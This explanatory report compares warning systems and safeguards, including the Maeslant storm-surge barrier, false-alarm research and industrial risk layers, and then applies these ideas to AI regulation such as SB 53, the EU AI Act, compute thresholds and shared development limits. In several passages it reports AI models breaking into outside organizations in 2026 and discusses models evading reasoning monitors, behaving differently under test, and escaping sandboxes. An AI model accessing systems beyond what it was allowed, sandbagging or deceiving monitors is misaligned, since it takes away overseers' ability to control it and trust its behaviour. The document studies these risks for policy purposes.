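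A manager can use the same calculation to compare the alarm with other protections. If the moderate alarm costs $20,000 a year to run, its net benefit is $276,000. A fire-resistant wall that halves the losses and costs $60,000 a year has a net benefit of $190,000. If the hotel can afford only one, it should buy the alarm. But the two together have a net benefit of about $314,000, so the wall is worth adding even though each prevents less than it would alone.

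Missed events also damage trust, as Paté-Cornell later pointed out, so raising the threshold doesn't necessarily make people more willing to respond. People also need to know how to respond to an alarm. She criticized the color-coded terrorism alerts that the US Department of Homeland Security used in the early 2000s because it was unclear what each alert meant and what people should do.

### How false alarms affect later responses

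Many people assumed that false alarms make the public less likely to heed a warning, but for a long time they had little evidence. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios. Other things being equal, a ratio one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

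Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis did not fully capture, which could explain some of the difference. But the result held when the false-alarm ratio was calculated over different areas and periods. The effect was also about as large as that of lead time. The study therefore suggests that the National Weather Service could not have reduced casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Better forecasts did help. The national false-alarm ratio fell over the period, which reduced deaths by an estimated 4% to 11%.

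Sättele uses a simpler measure in which a warning system's effectiveness is the probability that it detects an event multiplied by the probability that people comply:

effectiveness = probability of detection × probability of compliance

She applied it to an alarm at Illgraben in the Swiss Alps, which warns people crossing a riverbed of debris flows, fast mixtures of water and rock. She assumed that 95% of people would comply with a fully trusted alarm, based on studies of how many pedestrians and cyclists ignore red lights. To estimate how false alarms reduce compliance, she fitted a curve to an experiment with students. If F is the share of alarms that are false, compliance is

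0.95 × (1 − 0.66F − 0.34F²)

In an experiment with students, about 77% complied with alarms when a quarter were false, 56% when half were, and 30% when three-quarters were. At these rates, a system that detected 95% of debris flows but whose alarms were false half the time would be only about 53% effective. The exact figures deserve little weight because the students risked much less than hikers in a riverbed do, but the tornado study also suggests that false alarms reduce compliance.

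Specialists may react differently to false alarms. At Preonzo, a Swiss rockslide site where alerts go to the system's operators, Sättele left out the effect of false alarms because the operators appreciate regular signals. This supports sending weak alarms to a few trained people first. Swiss Federal Railways does something similar with nets that detect falling rocks. A traffic controller has 90 seconds to examine each alarm, and trains stop unless the controller classifies it as false.

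### A barrier that closes itself

The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam and Dordrecht from storm surges in the North Sea. Its two curved gates normally sit in docks on either side of a shipping canal 360 meters wide. When the sea is expected to rise too high, the docks fill with water and machines push the floating gates into the canal. The gates then take on water and sink to the bottom. Closing takes about two and a half hours on average.

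*A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer system called BOS decides when to close and open the barrier, while other systems control the pumps, valves, doors and machines. The designers worked to a maximum probability of failure on demand of 1 in 1,000. According to *Optimizing Storm Surge Barrier Performance* (Mooyaart, 2025), they automated the whole procedure to avoid human error. Staff can still take over if something breaks.

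It is easier to leave this decision to a computer than a decision about nuclear war, because a needless closure does so little harm. The barrier closes when forecasters expect the water to peak more than 3.0 meters above mean sea level, but Rotterdam's dikes should hold until about 3.6 meters. Mooyaart estimates how many times a year the sea will exceed a level of h meters with the formula

10^(−(h − 2.1) ÷ 0.75)

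By this calculation, water reaches 3.0 meters about once in 16 years and 3.6 meters about once in 100 years, so about five in six closures would be for storms the dikes could have withstood anyway. But the 0.6-meter margin allows for forecast errors. If a typical error is 0.2 meters, as in one of Mooyaart's examples, the forecast would miss only about one in 700 storms that would reach 3.6 meters.

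The Maeslant Barrier closed only once for a storm between 1997 and 2016, in November 2007 (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017, *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Maeslant Barrier*).

### A hundred times less reliable than planned

Soon after the barrier opened, experts at Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs it, began to doubt that it met the requirement of a 1 in 1,000 probability of a failed closure. A new analysis in 2003 put the probability at about 1 in 10.

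The estimated chance of failure was a hundred times higher because the assumptions behind it had changed, rather than the barrier itself. The designers had made one estimate for all software failures together. The new analysis made a separate estimate for each software task, and even the lowest value it allowed for a single task was higher than the designers' estimate for all software failures. The designers had also assumed that a first-rate safety organization would run the barrier, but Rijkswaterstaat had not set one up.

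Mooyaart's formula shows how much the barrier's reliability in closing mattered. Without a barrier, the sea would exceed the dikes' limit about once in 100 years. If the barrier fails to close one time in 1,000, such a flood should happen about once in 100,000 years; if it fails one time in 10, the flood should happen about once in 1,000 years. In the same model, the closed gates themselves give way only about once in a million years, so building them stronger would have reduced the flood risk by almost nothing. Mooyaart attributes more than 70% of Rotterdam's flood frequency to the barrier failing to close.

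Rijkswaterstaat concluded that it could not reduce the failure probability to 1 in 1,000 and accepted 1 in 100 instead. It also made formal plans for staff to repair faults during a closure and began to focus maintenance on the parts that contributed most to the risk. Mooyaart reports that even the looser requirement has been hard to meet, and that regular assessments have often put the failure probability above 1 in 100.

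These figures are estimates from a model with more than 1,200 pages of *fault trees*, diagrams that show how small failures combine into a big one. The agency's own reliability experts believe the assessment leaves out important ways the barrier could fail. *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact*, a 2025 thesis, examines the same concern. A model like this is probably more useful for finding the barrier's weakest parts than for showing that it meets an exact target.

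### The dikes behind the barrier

Rijkswaterstaat could accept a less reliable barrier because Rotterdam also has dikes, which stand whether or not anyone forecasts a storm. A 2006 study found that loosening the requirement to a 1 in 100 chance of failure would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometers of dike. The agency in effect used a little more standing protection to make up for a triggered safeguard ten times less reliable than planned.

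Dutch law sets a limit on how often barriers like this one may fail to close when needed, as Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) explains. It also limits each barrier's overall chance of failure in a year. Officials derived that yearly limit from the principle that a barrier's failures should add no more than 10% to the flood risk of the dikes behind it:

P(barrier fails) ≤ P(max) ÷ [10 × P(dike fails | barrier fails)]

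P(max) is the highest flood probability the law allows for the dike. If P(max) is 1 in 1,000 a year, and half of all barrier failures would also break the dike, the barrier may fail at most once in 5,000 years.

Rijkswaterstaat could calculate the combined risk more exactly, but then whether a barrier passed would depend on the condition of the dikes behind it. The agency wants the manager of each layer to have a clear duty, because otherwise one manager might have to do more work when another had done less.

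A barrier can also do harm by staying closed, because the rivers behind it keep flowing. *Storm surge barrier performance*, a journal article on the Maeslant barrier, ranks a successful closure during an extreme river flood as the second most important danger, after a failure to close. Yet Dutch law sets no limit on the chance that a barrier fails to reopen, and the 2026 evaluation recommends explicit requirements for reopening where it matters.

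The balance between barrier and dikes will change as the sea rises. By Mooyaart's formula, 25 centimeters of sea-level rise would make dangerous water levels slightly more than twice as frequent. Mooyaart finds that a two- to threefold increase in that frequency could justify making the limit on failed closures ten times stricter, depending on what better reliability costs.

### Testing what seldom runs

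Storms are too rare to show whether the barrier meets its requirement. If it failed 1% of the time, it would still have about a 5% chance of closing successfully 300 times in a row, so engineers would need roughly 300 successful closures in a row to be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%. At one storm closure every 16 years, that would take almost 5,000 years.

Rijkswaterstaat also closes the barrier once a year as a test. For the 2026 test, Port of Rotterdam's *Test closure on Nieuwe Waterweg and Hartelkanaal surge barriers* (2026) announced that all shipping on the two waterways would stop on 12 September. Such interruptions are part of keeping the barrier ready. Even with annual tests, confirming the 1% figure would take three centuries, and a test in calm weather strains the equipment less than a storm does.

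Tests are more useful for finding hidden faults. Suppose a part breaks λ times a year on average, and nobody notices until the next test. If the time between tests is T years, the chance that the part is broken when a storm arrives is about

½ × λ × T

A part that breaks about once every ten years has about a 5% chance of being broken at any given moment if engineers test it every year, but only about 0.4% if they test it every month. With annual testing, that part alone could make the barrier miss its 1% target. When Mooyaart and a group of experts reviewed a 2005 analysis of the barrier, one of their main recommendations was to test one of the barrier's systems every month instead of every four months.

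Software needs a different kind of check because it can be in far too many states to test individually. Beers and colleagues translated the 15,000 lines of code that specify one control system into a mathematical model with about 500 trillion possible states. They checked 40 rules that the system should obey, such as that a dock door counts as open only when at least two switches agree. Of these, 36 held immediately, most of the others held after rewording or a correction to the model, and one was fundamentally wrong. The check was incomplete because the researchers simplified the water levels and left out some combinations of failures. It was still timely, because Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace the control software.

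### Failures with a common cause

A *common-cause failure* happens when one problem disables several protections at once. While building their model, Beers and colleagues found that when some of the barrier's pumps failed, the control system could switch on more pumps than their shared electricity supply allowed. This could overload the supply, which makes the backup pumps much less useful.

A small weakness shared by a system and its backup can make them several times more likely to fail together. Suppose each of two pumps fails on 1% of demands. If their failures are independent, they will both fail once in 10,000 demands. If 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a bad batch of parts, they will both fail about six times in 10,000. Adding a third identical pump would reduce this only to about five in 10,000, because the shared problem would disable that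 pump too.

A different kind of backup is therefore often more useful than another copy of the same safeguard. Rotterdam's dikes need no electricity, software or forecasts, so most problems that could stop the barrier from closing would not damage them, although a severe storm puts both under strain. The older Hollandsche IJssel barrier, inland of Rotterdam, has two gates, one behind the other, which can fall under their own weight without outside power. This older barrier opened in 1958, but its second gate was not in place until 1976, so it had no backup gate for about 18 years.

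Repeated warnings can share a weakness too, as the three that OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face breach did.

### How much to rely on people

Engineers in industries such as oil refining and chemicals often estimate risk by multiplying the frequency of a dangerous event by the chance that each layer of protection fails. They commonly assume that a trained operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten (a probability of failure on demand of 0.1). Even that figure is justified only if the operator has clear instructions, enough time to act, and an alarm that doesn't depend on the equipment that has failed.

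Suppose pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years. An automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and an operator who hears an alarm fails one time in ten. The tank should then burst about once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm and the shutdown use the same pressure sensor, a broken sensor will disable both, so a cautious engineer will leave the operator out of the calculation and estimate one burst in 1,000 years.

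This is compatible with people having a substantial role at the Maeslant barrier. Its designers automated closure to avoid human error, but the most valuable improvement in Mooyaart's review was having people step in when the software fails. The 2005 fault trees, which left out such repairs, gave a 4% chance of failure. To reduce that to 1% by repairs alone, staff would have to fix three of every four failed closures, fewer than the nine in ten usually assumed. They would also be fixing a specific fault over a period of hours, after the decision to close had been made.

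Another of the group's main recommendations was to start one of the preparatory steps earlier, so that staff would have more time to repair a fault before the water got too high.

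## What AI laws and proposals require at all times

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require the largest developers to write a plan for managing severe risks, follow it and report serious incidents. These duties apply at all times to any model the law covers, but the companies usually decide what triggers stronger protection. The laws set no maximum failure rate for AI safeguards, unlike Dutch law, which limits how often a storm-surge barrier may fail to close.

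### Standing duties, company triggers

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks they pose. A developer can show compliance by signing the Act's code of practice and giving a safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). California's SB 53, which passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as covering much the same subjects, including transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

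| Duty or power | Law | What sets it off | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a written safety framework | EU code, SB 53, RAISE Act | Developing a model the law covers | Standing |
| Assessing severe risks | EU code, SB 53 | The same | Standing |
| Protecting models against theft | EU code, SB 53 | The same | Standing |
| Reporting serious incidents | EU code, SB 53, RAISE Act | An incident, though the company must always be able to detect and report one | Standing duty, triggered reports |
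| Adding safeguards for a more capable model | The company's own framework | The company's judgment that the model has reached a higher level of risk | Triggered |
| Investigations and fines | EU AI Act, SB 53 | A suspected violation | Triggered |

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the European code and SB 53. The framework sorts hacking, biological and other dangers into three tiers, and OpenAI will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable for its tier. For hacking, tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels in the company's voluntary policy. If OpenAI cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it, which brings precautionary activation into a document with legal force.

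The tiers for losing control of a model show the limits of this approach. A model reaches tier 2 partly by being able to reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. At tier 3, such monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. To assign these tiers, a company would therefore have to detect that a model is good at avoiding detection. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory. It also thinks monitoring a model after release may work better against manipulation of the public than testing the model beforehand.

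SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a promise to consider pausing "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to pause at a precise test score. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

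Those scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a short document may score lower than its actual practices deserve. But regulators also have to work from what the company wrote. The laws require triggers but do little to make them precise.

### Training compute as an entry test

To decide which models to cover, lawmakers start with the amount of computing used to train them. The EU Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. SB 53 sets its line at 10²⁶, ten times higher. Engineers can estimate the number before training starts with a common approximation:

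C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Training a model with 500 billion values on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, enough for the European rules to apply but not California's.

A computing threshold applies without anyone having to show that the model is dangerous. A model that hides its abilities during a test has still used the same amount of computing, so the threshold avoids much of the trouble that Anthropic had with its biology thresholds. However, it measures the computing that goes into a model, not its abilities, and developers keep learning to get more ability from each operation.

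Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that in December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations. These included models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes training after a model's first stage. SB 53 also counts that training, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall below California's threshold.

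This does not exempt Anthropic from the law. One model above the threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, and a commenter on the post points out that "most" is consistent with the strongest Claude models having used more compute. The European threshold probably still covers many of the others. But SB 53's duties for each frontier model could leave out some very capable models.

A fixed computing threshold also becomes less useful each year. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would need about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, below California's threshold, and 7 × 10²⁴ after three years, below Europe's. The same trend threatens proposed international agreements that would monitor only the largest computing clusters, according to backslashN.

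Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. A federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the objection of David Sacks, a technology investor, that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups. Sacks has a point, since more companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. How much that matters depends on what the law requires of those companies. A startup can manage to write a safety plan but not to build security against foreign intelligence services.

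### Models still in research

The AI Act exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption covers testing, including the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations in 2026. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

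In the case of the Hugging Face breach, if the lawyers are right, the Act may cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, but not the unreleased research model that did most of the damage.

The text of California's SB 53 goes further by requiring companies' frameworks to address internal use of their models. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around oversight. It is unclear whether a model counts as being in use during a test.

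Exempting research makes sense because scientists should not have to file a risk assessment for every small experiment. But the largest developers test their models at full capability before release, often with some protections turned off. Lawmakers could keep the exemption for small experiments and apply security and monitoring duties to any model above the compute threshold from the start of training. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use by then, so they can apply the compute test months before release.

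### Waiting for evidence

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. Japan acted too early with its earthquake-prediction law and entrenched measures that didn't work.

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues called for a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. The newsletter Transformer noted that this closely resembled if-then commitments. Both appeal to people who disagree about how great the danger is.

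Transformer criticizes people who ask for evidence without saying what evidence would be enough. Many of those calling for evidence-based policy at the time also opposed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. Someone who refuses to name a trigger may want no regulation at all. The criticism doesn't apply to Bommasani's group, which proposed naming triggers.

Even sincere supporters face a harder objection. The most convincing evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe, so governments have to act on weaker evidence, such as test results. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected, and a policy that waits for a clear result would then do nothing.

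Laws also take a long time to pass. Transformer gives the example of a law that takes 24 months to pass after a model crosses a tripwire. If that evidence arrived six months before the harm, the law would pass 18 months after the harm. Transformer therefore argued that governments should require companies to adopt and keep if-then commitments, but that it was premature to write particular thresholds into law. SB 1047 would have imposed such a requirement, and SB 53 imposes a similar one.

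GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies have powers to check their claims. Senator Scott Wiener's July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the approach to a group of experts that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. This is the best answer to the charge of delay, because lawmakers can require disclosure before they agree on the danger. Checking the claims matters as much as trusting companies, because companies know that reporting bad news will hurt them.

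### Shared limits on progress

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits". *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone. A new limit would then follow.

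Pachocki would base the limits partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers often convert it into *perplexity*:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. If loss falls from 2.0 to 1.6, perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 5.0. A developer would have to stop at an agreed value even if no test had found anything dangerous.

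Like Anthropic's October 2024 policy, the limits put the burden of proof on the developer, which would have to stop unless it could show that its oversight was good enough.

Kaplan welcomed the idea but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which can make a model much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 12 points lower, although such comparisons are rough because the companies measure these things differently. If developers limited only the first stage, they might also put more effort into the second, which could teach models bad behavior.

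Loss can also overstate gains in capability. According to Radar Digital, the evaluation organization METR estimated that OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Progress in measured capabilities sped up much less. A limit based on the earlier relationship between loss and capabilities could have stopped the company much earlier than intended.

Anthropic would combine several measures, including a finished model's abilities, how well it can escape monitoring, and the share of AI development work that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organizations, with about as much access as the company's own risk teams. These measures track the danger more directly than loss does. But a capable model might defeat the tests they rely on, so there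 is a case for also keeping one crude measure that such a model can't defeat.

Pachocki's version relies on each company to adopt the limits voluntarily. A rival that declines can continue without them, which is why Karnofsky did not want Anthropic to pause alone.

### Power to block, or a ban

Anthropic's draft bill also set out when the government could block a model. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This is a triggered safeguard with a high threshold, which the Hugging Face breach would not clearly meet.

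Anthropic's leaked draft AI safety bill infuriated safety advocates, who complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised changes. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing were too new to put into legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured. He argues that a company that circulates a bill has already allowed for compromise, so the draft shows what Anthropic would settle for.

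Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine Reason in November 2026. Congress has not passed it.

A ban is a clear example of a standing safeguard because it applies without proof that a particular system is dangerous. Someone would still have to decide whether a system has a precursor trait, so people could still dispute the tests. Reason claimed in a headline that the bill would criminalize existing AI. If the definitions are that broad, the ban's burdens would begin immediately.

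### Defenses outside the laboratories

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organizations to determine how fast it changes the world. They call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

Resilience means that society can withstand harm, whatever causes it. A hospital that can run for a week without its computers is safer from AI-assisted attacks, ordinary criminals and broken cables. This protection doesn't depend on a model reaching a capability threshold, and it works against a stolen model or one from a company that ignores the rules.

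It is also slow to build, and the work is spread across thousands of organizations that each have other things to pay for. Some harms may be too large to absorb. Backup systems are little help against an engineered pandemic that has spread widely, or against AI that people can no longer control.

### With no warning, or little danger

| Proposal | If no clear warning comes | If the danger is small |
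|---|---|---|
| Policies tied to evidence | Testing and planning continue, but stronger rules never start | Costs little |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Developers still stop at each limit until their oversight is good enough | Delays useful models |
| Anthropic's draft power to block models | The model stays available | Blocks few models, though companies still carry any standing duties |
| Ban on superintelligence | The banned systems stay banned | Gives up whatever those systems would have offered |
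| Societal resilience | Whatever has been built still works | Much of it is useful anyway |

The earlier formula for calling up reserves can show how much evidence each approach needs. If a measure costs C a year and removes a fraction e of a possible loss L, it is worth having when the yearly probability of that loss is above

p > C ÷ (e × L)

For a potential loss of $1 trillion, a disclosure law that costs $100 million a year and removes 1% of the risk would pay for itself if the annual probability of the loss were above 1%. A halt that costs $200 billion a year and removes 90% of the risk would pay for itself above about 22%. If resilience measures cost $5 billion a year, removed 20% of the risk and saved $4 billion a year in ordinary accidents and crime, their net cost would be $1 billion a year, and they would pay for themselves above 0.5%.

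All these figures are invented, and different ones could change the ranking. Much of the dispute is about p, the yearly chance of catastrophe. Someone who puts it at 30% can reasonably support a halt on the same evidence that leads someone at 1% to support disclosure.

### What governments did after the incidents

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced that the office had sent formal requests for information to leading developers. The requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't escape.

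Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but in December the Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. They could lead to a fine of up to 3% of yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in yearly sales. California caps fines for breaking a framework at $1 million per violation.

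Eleven weeks after a public and well-documented warning, officials had asked detailed questions, and after 20 weeks they were still reading the answers. This is not especially slow for a regulator that has to prove its case, and the requests may push companies to improve, but OpenAI had paused, restarted and paused its work again in less time.

California was also moving toward stricter rules. On 18 November, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the state's next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight. The incidents probably helped prompt this, and GovAI cites models' unauthorized access to outside databases as evidence that once-hypothetical risks have become real. But California had been working on frontier AI for more than a year before the breach, so it is hard to say how much difference it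 made.

A worse incident might bring a faster response, just as big earthquakes have sped up changes to building codes. The summer's breaches killed no one, and lawmakers had other priorities. European officials could act within months because legislators had given them the power before anyone knew what they would need it for.

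## Which AI safeguards should stand and which can wait

Creating a legal power before anyone needs it costs little, but other kinds of preparation and some false alarms cost far more. The table compares the main cases by how much warning people expected, how much they got, and the consequences of being wrong.

| Case | Lead time expected | Lead time received | Build time | Link that failed | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of standing protection |
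|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology threshold, 2025 | A safety margin between tests | Unclear, because the tests were ambiguous | 7 months or more | Recognition, though Anthropic acted anyway | Blocked harmless questions | Running filters all the time |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | None stated | 46, 14 and 6 days | Under a day to stop the test | Recognition and decision | Perhaps a day's delay | About 20% more computing for monitoring |
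| Israel, 1973 | 48 hours | 10 hours | 24 hours, plus travel | Recognition | Lost work, and more doubt about the next alarm | One person in 11 in uniform instead of one in 40 |
| US plan to rebuild its forces, 1990s | 2 years | No such threat came | Up to 4 years for closed production lines | Never tested | Needless rearmament | Defense spending a third higher than after the cuts |
| Tokai earthquake law, 1978–2017 | Up to a few days | No Tokai earthquake came | Short, with plans written in advance | Signal | ¥170 billion a day | Extra strength in every new building |
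| ShakeAlert | Seconds | At most 5 to 55 seconds off Cape Mendocino | Seconds to take cover | Delivery of some messages | About a minute | Building codes, which save about $12 per $1 |
| Missile warning, 1979–80 | About half an hour | No attack came | Minutes | Signal, which was false | Possibly a nuclear war | Submarines at sea all year |
| Maeslant barrier | Hours, from a storm forecast | Enough in 2007 | About 2.5 hours | Action, in engineers' estimates | Some hours' delay for ships | Higher dikes |

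The Tokai law depended on a signal that nobody knew how to find. Israel and OpenAI had plenty of signals, but people misread them, so more sensors would have helped little. Triggering is easier for the Maeslant barrier and ShakeAlert because they respond to physical measurements that few people dispute, and they do little harm when they are wrong.

Cheap false alarms do not guarantee action, however, as OpenAI's on-call staff showed when they let the test run in June.

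A few famous cases cannot show how often warning chains work, so a developer or government has to make its own estimate and work out its implications.

### A cost rule

Suppose that a developer can afford only one safeguard against some danger, and has to choose between a standing and a triggered one. The choice depends on eight quantities:

- h, the chance each year that the danger arises
- L, the loss if nothing stops it
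- S, the yearly cost of standing protection
- a, the share of the loss that standing protection prevents
- R, the yearly readiness cost of the triggered safeguard
- A, the cost each time the triggered safeguard starts
- f, the number of times a year that a false alarm starts it
- b, the share of the loss it prevents if it starts in time

The answer also depends on q, the chance that the whole warning chain works. The expected yearly cost of standing protection is what the developer pays for it plus the losses that still get through:

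S + hL(1 − a)

A triggered safeguard costs money to keep ready and more each time it starts, whether the alarm is real or false. Losses get through when the chain breaks or the safeguard falls short:

R + A(hq + f) + hL(1 − qb)

Standing protection is the better single choice when its total is lower, which is the same as saying

S − R − A(hq + f) < hL(a − qb)

The left side is the extra money that standing protection costs, and the right side is the extra loss it prevents.

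This illustration uses invented values: h = 0.02, L = 1,000, S = 10, a = 0.8, R = 1, A = 5, f = 0.2 and b = 0.9. With these values, the danger arises about once in 50 years, and the triggered safeguard starts needlessly once in five years.

| | No protection | Standing | Triggered, q = 0.35 | Triggered, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed yearly cost | 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of starting it | 0 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
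| Losses that remain | 20 | 4 | 13.70 | 7.40 |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 15.74 | 9.47 |

If the chain works 35% of the time, standing protection costs 7.97 more than the triggered safeguard but prevents 9.7 more in losses, so it is the better choice. If the chain works 70% of the time, standing protection costs 7.93 more and prevents only 3.4 more in losses, so the triggered safeguard is clearly better. The two are equally good when q, the probability that the chain works, is about 0.45.

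In the earlier example of a warning chain, making the last link certain to work raised q from 0.35 to about 0.50, which is just enough here to make the triggered safeguard the better choice. A developer may therefore gain more from rehearsing a shutdown than from buying a new barrier.

With q at 0.7, the triggered safeguard could have about one false alarm a year, five times as many as in the example, and still cost less than standing protection. But false alarms could make people slower to respond, which would lower q.

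The rule works with averages, which suits losses that society can absorb and repair. For a loss from which nobody could recover, L should be far larger than any direct estimate of damage, and people will disagree about how large.

### When it pays to have both

A second safeguard has to earn its cost from the losses that the first one lets through. If the two fail independently, adding standing protection to a triggered safeguard pays when

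S < hLa(1 − qb)

and adding a triggered safeguard to standing protection pays when

R + A(hq + f) < hL(1 − a)qb

In the example with q at 0.7, adding standing protection would cost 10 and prevent only 5.92 in further losses, so it is better to use the triggered safeguard alone. If the yearly hazard doubles to 0.04, using both safeguards has the lowest cost, at 15.10, compared with 16.94 for the triggered safeguard alone and 18 for standing protection alone.

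That result depends on the chain still working 70% of the time after the barrier has failed. A common-cause failure would make the chain less likely to work, as with a fault in the shared power supply that could disable the Maeslant barrier's backup pumps. With AI, the model can be the common cause, because one clever enough to get out of a sandbox may also be able to mislead a monitor. If the chain worked only 20% of the time after the barrier failed, the pair would cost 18.70, more than either safeguard alone.

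Pairing a monitor with a physical limit on the network connection is better than pairing it with a second monitor that reads the same written reasoning.

### How long AI security takes to build

The value of q depends heavily on build time, because a safeguard that isn't ready before the harm occurs contributes nothing. Security for model weights takes longer to build than any other major AI safeguard.

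In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 opportunistic professionals, and level 3 criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hackers. Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND's benchmark designs call for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

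RAND judged that a company could carry out most of the urgent recommendations within about a year if it made them a priority. Level 5, which RAND considered impossible in 2024, would take much longer. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that level 5 could take five years of research and development.

The slowest safeguards to put in place involve buildings and chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on work that companies must plan years ahead, such as building shielded facilities and buying suitable hardware. Chipmakers need years to add security features, so an AI company has to request them while the chip is still being designed. The group behind the standard wants developers to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding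 to.

Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought its level 3 design would be enough to stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A company could therefore spend heavily on level 5 without knowing whether a, the share of losses it prevents, is high or close to zero.

### How fast the models change

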